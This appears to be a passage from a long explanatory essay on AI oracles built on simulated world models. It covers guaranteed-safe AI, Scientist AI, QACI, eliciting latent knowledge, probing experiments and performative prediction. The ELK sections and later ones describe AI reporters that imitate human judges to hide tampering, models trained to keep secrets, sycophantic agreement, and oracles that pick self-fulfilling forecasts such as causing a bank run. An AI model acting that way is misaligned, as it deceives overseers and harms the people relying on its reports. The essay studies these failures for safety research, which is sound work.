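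For example, the health agency might require that the chance of malaria deaths rising in any district be below one in 1,000. A thousand simulated runs without a rise would not establish this, but a proof could cover every case the model allows. If the verifier found such a proof, it would not matter whether the AI that wrote the release schedule was honest.

The proof is only about the model, however, so trust in the plan depends on trust in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of modelling the world by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

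- **Level 0:** There is no explicit world model, only assumptions buried in the AI and its training data.
- **Level 1:** The model is a trained simulator whose workings people can't read.
- **Level 2:** A learned system generates models of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed.
- **Level 3:** Human experts fully audit the models of cause and effect, which an AI may have helped to write.
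- **Level 4:** A formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** No model is necessary, because the specification holds in every possible world.

A design can use strict models for its sensors and looser ones for society. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing everything people might plausibly do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. The agency wouldn't have to predict how many villagers will keep using bed nets if it could prove that the release is safe whether all of them do or none. This approach errs on the side of caution, and no plan will pass if the list includes a saboteur who ruins any programme.

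Critics might say that the world is too complex and chaotic for any model to support such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a plan is provably safe in the model over *n* steps, and the chance that the model goes wrong at each step is at most *ε*. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With one step per day for ten years and a one in 10,000 chance of error each day, the formula guarantees about 69%. Guaranteeing 99% would require an error rate of about one in 360,000 per day. The formula is useful, but it requires knowing *ε*, the chance of error per step, which back-testing can't establish for new situations.

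Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to predict only the consequences of one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. The attacker's model may also be unreadable to humans. They reply more convincingly that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

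### Checking an AI-written Earth line by line

David "davidad" Dalrymple had already proposed an unusually ambitious version of this, the Open Agency Architecture. Kolly and Segerie explain it in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, based on discussions with him. Language models close to human-level general intelligence would read about two million scientific papers and turn the useful knowledge into one formal world model, or more likely a collection of competing ones. People would check the result line by line.

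Software like that used by programming teams would record each change to the world model and who approved it, and each change would be small enough for one expert to understand fully. The model would work at several scales, adding chemistry to a simulated room only if someone in it was doing a chemistry experiment. Developers would then train an AI inside the model and try to prove that the AI's strategy avoided the harms on a list that governments and other groups had negotiated.

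To address the trust objection, people would check what the AI wrote before approving the model. The amount of reading may be manageable. If the model had 100 million lines and a reviewer could check 100 an hour (both invented numbers), one complete review would take a million hours, or about 600 people working for a year. Three independent reviewers who each caught 90% of the errors would together miss one error in 1,000.

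But line-by-line review doesn't find missing lines. If nobody has written down that the mosquitoes carry a second disease, every line could be correct and the prediction still disastrously wrong. The planned mathematics, infra-Bayesianism, is meant to help by using a set of models and choosing plans based on the worst of them. The set can't include a possibility that nobody has thought of, though. Kolly and Segerie also report a claim that only three people fully understand infra-Bayesianism.

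The plan also depends on what its supporters call the scientific sufficiency hypothesis, the claim that people can build a simulation precise enough that good behaviour inside it ensures good behaviour outside. Kolly and Segerie write that the model need only cover quantum chemistry and larger scales. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry replied that "only" greatly understated the difficulty. Calculating the quantum motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and Earth contains about 10^48 such cubes. Researchers also can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor.

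Others in the discussion thought this demanded too much. One described the proposed model as a very coarse projection of the world, and another expected specialised AI systems to handle the chemistry, as AlphaFold handles proteins. A third suggested giving up some precision and testing the AI in many different simulated worlds instead. They guessed this could give 80% confidence in the approach, while davidad seemed to want more than 95%.

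In an exchange about computer security, a commenter asked whether the model would have to contain every undiscovered software flaw that an AI might exploit. The person who replied said it wouldn't, because the checkers could reject any action that the model couldn't rule out as an exploit. A coarse model can therefore be good enough for safety if it reliably flags what it doesn't cover. The danger is that the checkers will reject almost everything useful, and the person who replied noted that a useless system would also be safe.

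This settles part of the dispute, but it is more useful for a safety check than for an oracle. If the model's result is inconclusive, people vetting an AI's action can reject the action, but the health agency still doesn't know how many people will die.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, took up related ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme is a step towards developing the methods and does not aim to simulate the planet. In their roadmap for the larger plan, Kolly and Segerie hoped for commitments from leading AI companies in late 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium by 2029. The 2028 and 2029 deadlines haven't passed, but one commenter thought the simulation would take closer to 60 years than six.

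### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded the non-profit research organisation LawZero, proposes building the model in a way that never gives it a reason to mislead. He and his colleagues describe this design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. In the short term, they planned to adapt an existing AI system into a guardrail that would estimate the danger of another AI's actions and block the riskiest. In the longer term, they wanted to train a system from scratch.

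*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument mathematically. Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor honest.

An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "the mosquitoes are harmless" learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would instead record that a certain company made this claim on a certain date, and treat whether the mosquitoes are harmless as an unknown to estimate. The company's wish to sell mosquitoes would then help explain the claim, and training would not push the predictor to imitate that wish. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the data this way must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for doing it.

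Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Developers would judge each version only by how well it explains a fixed set of data. If they instead kept whichever version led to the best real-world outcomes, they would be selecting for predictors that influence events.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. Then at every stage of training

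P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

As an invented example, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are actually small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and a guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share is that small almost entirely because the example assumes independence. A single false belief, such as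 that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of predictors with that belief might be nearer 1%.

In practice, people cannot calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could train many predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. Back-testing a single model has the same limit.

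The guardrail has a similar gap. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by more than a set amount. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds by only 0.01, and the increases added up, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable steps could combine like this, and say that developers must check the whole sequence separately.

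The theorem also does not cover harm from missing data, deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, or a rigged prior or dataset. An untrusted AI that prepared the data could mislead everyone through an honest predictor. Bengio's most urgent request to AI companies, in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, was to stop using untrusted AI to design the next generation of systems.

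Scientist AI would give the health agency a less vivid answer than a simulated Earth. The agency would get a probability, perhaps with the intermediate claims behind it, but couldn't follow a village through the ten years. However, Scientist AI should report uncertainty where the evidence is thin. A probability near 50% that villagers will abandon their bed nets would be more useful than a detailed simulation that confidently predicts the wrong outcome.

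An honest predictor would still be easy to turn into an agent, as Tallinn warned Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio now intends to do this because customers want agents. He would ask the predictor which actions would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which seems sensible even if the theorem's assumptions hold.

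At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government support. Bengio thought a full-scale version would cost billions. Wiblin notes that critics expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are advancing so fast.

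## Finding the answer inside the simulation

Suppose someone runs a perfect simulation of Earth to find out whether a peace treaty would hold for ten years. The output is a very long list of particle positions. Nothing in it is labeled "Earth", "alive" or "treaty", so they still don't know whether the treaty held.

A weather model doesn't have this problem because its programmers named every quantity in advance. But much of the appeal of a detailed simulation is that it would produce things nobody wrote into it, such as wars and drug-resistant parasites, and those wouldn't be named.

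### Marking a place with metal tiles

The applicant who proposed copying a civilization onto an ancient Earth had to solve part of this problem so that the computer could find the "vessel" full of researchers. The applicant would fix a flag above the vessel, made of a square grid of tiles, each either chromium or zirconium. The two metals stand for 0 and 1, so the tiles can encode data closely tied to this planet. The applicant suggested all of Wikipedia, but thought a few bytes would probably be enough. Both metals are rare enough that such a grid would not form naturally, but common enough to buy. Once the computer finds the flag, it copies a fixed volume beneath it.

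To find a tile, the computer first has to find atoms. The applicant ignores quantum mechanics and assumes that the model lists quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. A neutron is any place with exactly two "down" quarks, one "up" quark and no others within a neutron's radius. The computer identifies protons in a similar way, then groups the protons and neutrons into atoms. It can then count the atoms of each of the 118 elements in any volume and divide by the volume to get each element's density.

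The tile score measures how far a volume differs from a typical tile:

*S* = Σ |*d*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)| / *σ*(*k*), summed over *k* = 1 to 118

Here *d*(*k*) is the density of element *k* in the volume, *μ*(*k*) is its average density in a sample of real tiles, and *σ*(*k*) is its standard deviation in that sample. Dividing by the standard deviation gives little weight to impurities that vary a lot between real tiles.

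Two elements are enough to show how this works. Pure chromium has about 83 atoms per cubic nanometre, and pure zirconium about 43. Suppose the sampled chromium tiles average 83 chromium atoms and 0.10 zirconium atoms per cubic nanometre, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05 (the impurity and both deviations are invented). The computer tests five volumes:

| Volume | Chromium | Zirconium | Score as a chromium tile |
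|---|---|---|---|
| Real chromium tile | 82.5 | 0.15 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Impure alloy | 73 | 1.10 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Air | 0 | 0 | 166 + 2 = 168 |
| Zirconium tile | 0.1 | 43 | 166 + 858 = 1,024 |
| Perfect forgery | 83 | 0.10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The formula as first posted added up the differences before taking the absolute value. The alloy has too little chromium and too much zirconium, so its two differences would have cancelled (−20 + 20) and given it a perfect score of zero. The applicant noticed the mistake seven hours after posting. The formula would also divide by zero for many of the 118 elements, because they would be absent from every sampled tile and their standard deviation *σ* would be zero. A small change, setting a minimum value for *σ*, would fix this.

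The forgery is a more serious problem. Real tiles vary, so a typical one scores about 1.6 in this example, while a forgery that matched the average composition exactly would score zero. The computer looks for the position and orientation with the lowest score, so it would choose the forgery over the real flag. The applicant knew that aliens or a hostile AI might make such a copy and considered adding the distances to nearby galaxies to the score, which would rule out copies in distant parts of the universe. A forgery ten light years away would be harder to exclude, because the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years from both places.

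The applicant suggested that the simulated civilization could also use the tiles to send a message out, by filling its output vessel with chromium and zirconium checkerboards that encode a mathematical expression. The computer would score each square as chromium and as zirconium, then read the digit from the lower score.

This works only for objects that somebody has labelled in advance, and nobody attaches a tile to a death from malaria. A programmer could define a death as a body whose heart has stopped for an hour, but the count would include some patients during heart surgery. Defining whether a treaty held is even harder, because a platoon that crosses a border by mistake moves in much the same way as one that is invading.

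### Replacing a question file

People inside the simulation already know what deaths and treaties are, so another approach is to ask one of them the question and read the reply from a computer file. Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), similarly replaces one question with another in a simulated world, but does so to define an AI's goal.

The procedure begins when a computer generates a large file of random data, perhaps a gigabyte, and shows it to the user as the "question". The user thinks for a day and sends back an "answer" file, and only then does the main part of the AI start. Its goal depends on what the answer would have contained if the question had been different, for instance "What should the AI's goal be?" The AI has to work this out by simulating the user in detail or by making a rougher guess.

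Like the metal flag, the random data precisely identifies one place and time, and it doesn't need to mean anything to do this. The chance that an independent random gigabyte would match it is one in 2^8,000,000,000.

To make this mathematical, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines a "carver", a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. Another function then puts different data back in its place. The same carver would return garbage in most other worlds, but the hope is that correct results occur often enough to outweigh the garbage. Leake and Persson worked out the mathematics of the plan at Orthogonal, an AI safety organisation, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

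It is hard to define where a file is. On a hard disk, a file is a pattern of magnetised regions, and the definition has to include a rule for turning that pattern into ones and zeros. A complicated enough rule can "find" any file in any rock. So the definition would give weights to many locations, such as 40% for one and 25% for another, and people would have to hope that the right locations got most of the weight. Leake also wanted to require that the question come before the answer, and the answer before the AI starts. Otherwise the AI could fill the future with fake question files that were easier to find than the real one.

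A day is too short to solve a hard problem, so the simulated user can answer by requesting another round, with a new question that includes the notes from the previous round. People who discussed the proposal found many ways this chain could break. The user might be hit by a truck on a walk, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and send gibberish that the AI treats as a goal. One suggested fix was to ask a thousand slightly different versions of the question in each round and ignore garbled replies. This would guard against accidents like the dropped cup, but not against a mistake the user makes every time.

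The applicant compared QACI with the civilization plan. QACI needs little more than a precise definition of a counterfactual, because the AI can infer the laws of physics from the world in which the question file exists. The civilization plan needs those laws in advance, but it needs only one call. QACI may need a large and complicated network of calls, and an error or a seductive bad idea could spread from one call to the next. The user in QACI also lives in the present, when somebody else might switch on a dangerous AI before the day is over. QACI's answer is easier to extract because it is already a file.

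The health agency could also use the file replacement to question someone inside the simulation. After ten simulated years, the programmers would replace a document in the health minister's inbox with a question about malaria deaths, then read the reply a day later. Nobody would have to define death in terms of atoms. But the minister would report the official statistics, which leave out deaths that no doctor saw, and might have political reasons to make the numbers look better.

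### Letting people watch

The agency's staff could instead inspect the simulation themselves. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2012 reply about tool AI suggested showing video and audio of what a simulated user would see and hear if the real user followed the AI's plan, with subtitles for the simulated user's thoughts. The AI would run the simulation many times with random variations about as large as the differences between the simulation and reality. It could then reject any plan whose results varied too much, or make the user watch all the runs. The commenter thought having to watch an action a thousand times would also discourage frivolous use.

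The suggestion responded to another participant, who had asked how anyone would display a plan worked out in an altered model of the world, and whether anyone would check for systematic differences between the consequences in that model and those in the true one. The participant said that worry alone was reason never to build such a system literally.

Random variations don't remove the worry, because every run can share the same mistake, as the health agency's runs did about bed nets. The commenter's proposal to rewire the simulated user's brain, so that the user always did what the AI said, would add such a mistake to every run. If the plan were a course of tablets with unpleasant side effects, none of the thousand videos would show a patient who stopped taking the tablets. To choose the right variations, the programmers would have to know how the simulation differs from reality, and if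 they knew that, they could correct the simulation.

Other participants thought the display problem was exaggerated, much as Karnofsky had argued with his route map example. An engineer can show a transistor design in a blueprint without modelling the reader's mind, and so without choosing the picture for its effect on the reader. This is a good argument where standard displays exist, as they do for blueprints, whose required contents engineers agree on, but there is no standard drawing that shows whether a treaty held.

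Pictures can also mislead when the simulation is accurate. Suppose the treaty bans missiles, and simulated inspectors have installed a camera in a depot. One night a simulated general removes the missiles and leaves painted wooden copies. The camera shows a full depot, exactly as a real one would, and anyone outside the simulation who watches the footage will believe the missiles are still there.

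The programmers have an advantage over the inspectors because they can place a viewpoint anywhere, including inside a missile or in the truck that drove away. But they first have to suspect the depot, out of all the places in the world. Looking inside the missile also works only if the simulation represents its interior. If the world model is a neural network trained to predict camera footage, it might produce the correct picture of the depot without giving the programmers any way to view it from behind. Any information the network has about the wooden copies is somewhere in its internal numbers.

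### Reports of what a human would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. Yet information about the tampering must in some sense be inside the predictor, since it could not otherwise have predicted the video so accurately.

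The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on situations simple enough to label confidently. But this training could produce at least two very different reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

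Suppose people label 10,000 videos correctly. The human simulator and the direct translator both get every one right, so training does not favour the direct translator, which is the honest one. They give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when people need the reporter most. If people mislabel 50 of the videos in ways that a model could learn to predict, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes and scores 10,000, while a direct translator with perfect knowledge scores 9,950.

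A simulated Earth could help because its programmers can stage a deception and know the truth. They could have the general swap the missiles in a thousand different ways and label the footage accordingly. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar strategy for the SmartVault, in which one person tampers with the camera and then labels the video that fooled the others. This defeats a reporter that imitates a naive viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

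Christiano and colleagues also looked for a feature of the human simulator, other than its answers, that training could penalise. One candidate was complexity, since a direct translator only has to match human concepts to their representations in the predictor, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. If the predictor works in terms of atoms, however, the translation must go from atoms to molecules to solid objects to people. It may become longer than a description of a human viewer, and a penalty on complexity would then favour the human simulator. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to attach a trained reporter to an exact simulation.

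*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for waiting until the predictor has worked out the final video, since an honest reporter could answer as soon as the predictor had worked out the theft. But a competent thief tampers with the camera first, which makes it certain that the viewer will believe the diamond is safe before the theft has happened. When asked whether the diamond is safe, a bad reporter that looks for the earliest point at which the viewer's belief is certain can answer "yes" sooner than an honest one can answer "no".

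The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. It paid $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, for proposals that survived the counterexamples already known. Its *ELK prize results* sorts the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each family.

Several proposals start from two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, while a direct translator gives different answers. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary between worlds with the same footage. But a human simulator can earn the same reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the explanations that fit the video.

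One prizewinning idea imagines a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each attempt after that. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. An honest reporter describes the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, while a human simulator suddenly changes its answer, so training could penalise sudden changes. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences, where the small edit of adding the word "not" can reverse what a sentence says about the world. This objection is weaker for a simulator that stores positions in space, though the center notes that a small change in a ball's momentum can still abruptly change where it ends up.

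These counterexamples are cases that might occur, and the center deliberately looks for the worst one. They don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. In one passage of the original report, Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about simulated worlds in particular. They imagine aliens giving humanity the code that runs our universe, along with a program that turns its state into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules, but people who could watch the simulation run might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The right match might be obvious once they found it. The researchers wanted an account of how people would recognise it, but did not have one.

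### An impossibility result and its limits

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider most probable. It generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

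One example is an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. Engineers train it on correctly labeled code that they can assess themselves. The AI might learn to identify correct code, or it might learn to predict what the engineers would say. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to find.

According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn, every fully capable AI will be an evaluation simulator, because imitating the mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly. In the other theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method that has no preference among AIs that perform equally well *may* produce the evaluation simulator.

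The second theorem is weaker than the title suggests. It rules out certainty but doesn't estimate how often the bad outcome would occur. It also covers only training methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it might not apply to a method that examines the AI's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability, the study of those internals, for later work. Their setting is also easier than a simulated Earth, because they assume that the AI and the humans divide the world into the same variables. That assumption fails if the AI represents the world in terms of atoms while its users think in terms of treaties.

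They add that their results apply equally to systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI. The theorems may not describe that design in practice, however, because Bengio and colleagues want to train it to explain data rather than to win an evaluator's approval.

### What experimenters have managed to read

Researchers have tried to read knowledge out of existing language models, usually with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal numbers (its hidden states).

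*Inside-Out* (2025) looked for facts that a model represents internally but doesn't reveal in its output. The researchers trained a probe mostly on questions the model could answer. For each question, they paired the model's usual correct answer with a wrong one, which they got by making its word choices more random until it got the question wrong. The probe therefore had to tell right answers from wrong ones, not just detect which questions the model found easy. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that *Inside-Out* found a relative gap of 40% between internal and visible knowledge.

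Their own experiment suggests that a good deal of such knowledge is less hidden than it seems. They gave a small language model 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid and half contained one change that made them false. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200, so it was right exactly half the time. But a probe trained on other types of argument distinguished valid conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen valid conclusion a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

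Villuri and colleagues then compared the scores the model gave to the words "yes" and "no" just before answering. The difference between the two scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without a probe. "Yes" had a larger lead when the conclusion was valid, but "no" never scored higher, even when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other types of argument raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, the difference in scores had an AUC of 0.98 and the probe 0.99, so the probe added almost nothing.

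This is encouraging for people who want to read a model easily, but it doesn't test whether a readout is honest. People knew the right answer to every logic problem, so a probe that had learned "this conclusion is valid" and one that had learned "a careful human would call this valid" would have performed identically, just as the two SmartVault reporters do in training.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the training instead. Each training example includes a description of how good the model's evaluator is. When people later use the model, they tell it that the evaluator is excellent, even if no evaluator that good took part in the training. For a simulated Earth, developers might train a reporter with labels such as "the judge saw one camera" and "the judge saw ten cameras", then ask their real questions under the label "the judge saw everything".

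In one experiment, the model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the imaginary evaluator was swayed. Models trained without labels stating this accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. Models trained with the labels, and then told that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, accepted 21.6% on average. The model learned to use the label in six of the nine training runs, and in the other three it stayed close to the original model's tendency to agree with the user.

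A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. It gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model, which was not trained on the articles, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. The AI that graded the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication.

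The addition task is also easier than the problem that motivated it. Whenever the label described an evaluator who was hard to sway, false agreement earned a reward below 1, so training already rewarded the model more for telling the truth. The final label only extended a pattern the model had seen. In the SmartVault, no training example can reward the reporter for revealing a trick that every available judge would miss.

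Some models also hide things because their makers trained them to. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used models with a secret, in one case a word the model must never say, and had an automated auditor try to discover it. The auditor did better with information from inside the model than with the conversation alone, but other techniques worked even better. One reason was that a model asked directly for its secret could refuse without representing the secret internally, so in many runs the information from inside the model didn't contain it.

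Villuri and colleagues found the same limit in a simpler task. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant had finished at a particular point. The false endpoints were the true endpoints of other ants, so the point alone didn't reveal the answer. On short routes, the probe reached an AUC of 0.70, against 0.59 for the "yes" and "no" scores. On routes too long for the model to follow, the probe reached only 0.58, because the model had mostly not computed the ant's position. A world model could likewise predict a government's statements about a treaty from the wording of its earlier ones, without computing whether the missiles had moved.

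## When the prediction changes what it predicts

People who read an answer from a simulated Earth may act on it, and so change the real Earth that the simulation tries to match. If the health agency learns that its mosquito release will save 40,000 lives, newspapers will report the figure, and some villagers may stop using bed nets because they expect malaria to disappear. An accurate simulation of the next ten years would therefore have to include the simulator, the people who read its answer and what they do in response. This can matter a great deal for elections, banks and epidemics, but it hardly matters for rainfall, because no forecast changes the rain.

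### A simulator that contains itself

An exact simulation that includes its own computer can't run faster than the real world. Suppose the computer performs *N* operations per second. Its simulated copy also performs *N* operations in each simulated second, and an exact simulation has to reproduce all of them. That takes the real computer at least one real second, even if simulating the rest of the planet requires no computation. A forecast of the world one year ahead would therefore take at least a year to compute. Adding processors would not help, because the simulated copy would have them too.

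The copy also runs a simulation, which contains another copy, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* concludes that this endless nesting makes it impossible to simulate our universe exactly from within. Wolpert (2024) disagrees in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can work with a complete description of itself. Wolpert uses this theorem to prove that a universe could contain a computer that simulates that whole universe, provided the computer's memory can keep growing. The proof is purely mathematical, and he leaves open whether our physics permits such a machine.

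The nesting is harmless in his version because each copy lags behind the one that contains it. If the computer needed two seconds to simulate each second, then after eight years the simulated world would have reached year four, the world inside it would have reached year two, and the world inside that would have reached year one. Even a perfect simulation this slow would be useless as an oracle, because it would only show the past.

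The operation count assumes that the computer has no shortcut for predicting itself. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, shows that no shortcut can work for every machine. Suppose a program could predict any machine's yes-or-no decision within the same time limit as the machine. Somebody could then build a machine that uses the program to predict its own answer and gives the opposite one, making the prediction wrong. Any method that correctly predicts every machine must therefore sometimes take longer than the machine it predicts. Shortcuts can still exist for particular machines, such as one that always answers "yes".

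The plan to copy researchers onto an ancient Earth avoided the regress because that Earth contained no copy of the planner's computer. A simulation of the present can avoid it by being approximate. The critic of the plan to have a seed AI simulate many futures distinguished emulation, which reproduces every step of a system and is therefore subject to the speed limit, from simulation, which can avoid the limit by simplifying the system. The health agency, for example, could replace the simulated computer with one line of code that delivers a report to the simulated agency on 1 March.

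But somebody has to decide what to put in that report. The same critic noticed that this problem arises even for an AI that shuts down after its last simulation. The AI can't predict exactly what the world will be like when it finishes, because by then people will have seen some of the possible futures and reacted to them. It would have to find a result that stays correct after people have read it.

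### Two correct forecasts of a bank run

There may be several such results. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. A simpler formula than the one in their paper is enough to show the problem. If the newspaper announces a probability *p*, suppose the actual probability becomes

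*f*(*p*) = 0.05 + 0.95*p*²

A forecast stays correct after publication if *p* = 0.05 + 0.95*p*². The solutions are 1/19 (about 5.3%) and 1. If the newspaper announces 5.3%, the chance of a run is 5.3%. If it announces 100%, everybody withdraws their money and the bank fails. Both forecasts are accurate, so asking the AI for an accurate forecast does not determine which one it should give.

The way people score the AI may determine it, however. The table uses the Brier score, for which lower is better.

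| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0.0500 |
| 2.7% | 5.1% | 0.0487 |
| 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.0499 |
| 50% | 28.8% | 0.2500 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Even with no ill will towards the bank, an AI that chose its forecast to get the best expected score would announce a 100% chance of a run and cause it, because an event that is sure to happen can be predicted perfectly. Rubi and Johannes raise a more alarming version of this concern in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI.

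The second row shows a subtler failure. If the newspaper refused to print high numbers, the AI would get its best score by announcing 2.7% when the actual chance was 5.1%. Understating the risk calms depositors a little, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the probability that results from announcing it. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. For questions with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but even these rules favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. No such rule exists for three or more outcomes.

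They suggest instead training the AI by treating the actual probability as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, then repeating the process. In the example above, an AI that started at 90% would move to 82%, 69%, 50%, 29%, 13%, 6.6%, 5.4% and finally 5.3%. It would reach the harmless forecast from any starting point below 100%. But this depends on the formula. The paper's formula has self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, and the same process leads from 50% to 10% but from 70% to 90%. An unlucky starting point could still ruin the bank, but the training would not favour that outcome.

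With a simulated Earth, the programmers could decide what the simulated newspaper prints and try every announcement from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. With 1,000 runs for each of the 21 announcements, the standard error of each estimated probability would be at most 1.6 percentage points. People could then see how the event's probability changes with the announcement and choose which forecast to publish, instead of leaving the choice to a scoring rule. The simulated Earth wouldn't need to contain another simulation, because the programmers would type in each announcement themselves.

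This is an advantage, but the curve depends entirely on how the simulated depositors react to the news, and approximate simulations predict such reactions least reliably. Whoever publishes the forecast would also be deciding how to influence depositors, and an editor who saw the curve might be tempted to print 0%.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. Each time the oracle answers a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure". In that case nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the oracle. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

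*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states their true expectation. One example is −(*F* − *o*)².

Since the oracle can earn a reward only for unread answers, its best strategy is to state what *F* would be on average if nobody read the answer. It has no reason to choose an answer for its effect on readers, even if it is extremely good at persuasion.

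If nobody reads a forecast about the bank, the chance of a run is 5%, so the oracle forecasts 5%. When the newspaper publishes this, the chance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05², or about 5.2%. The published number is therefore slightly too low, but the oracle can no longer give the disastrous forecast of 100%.

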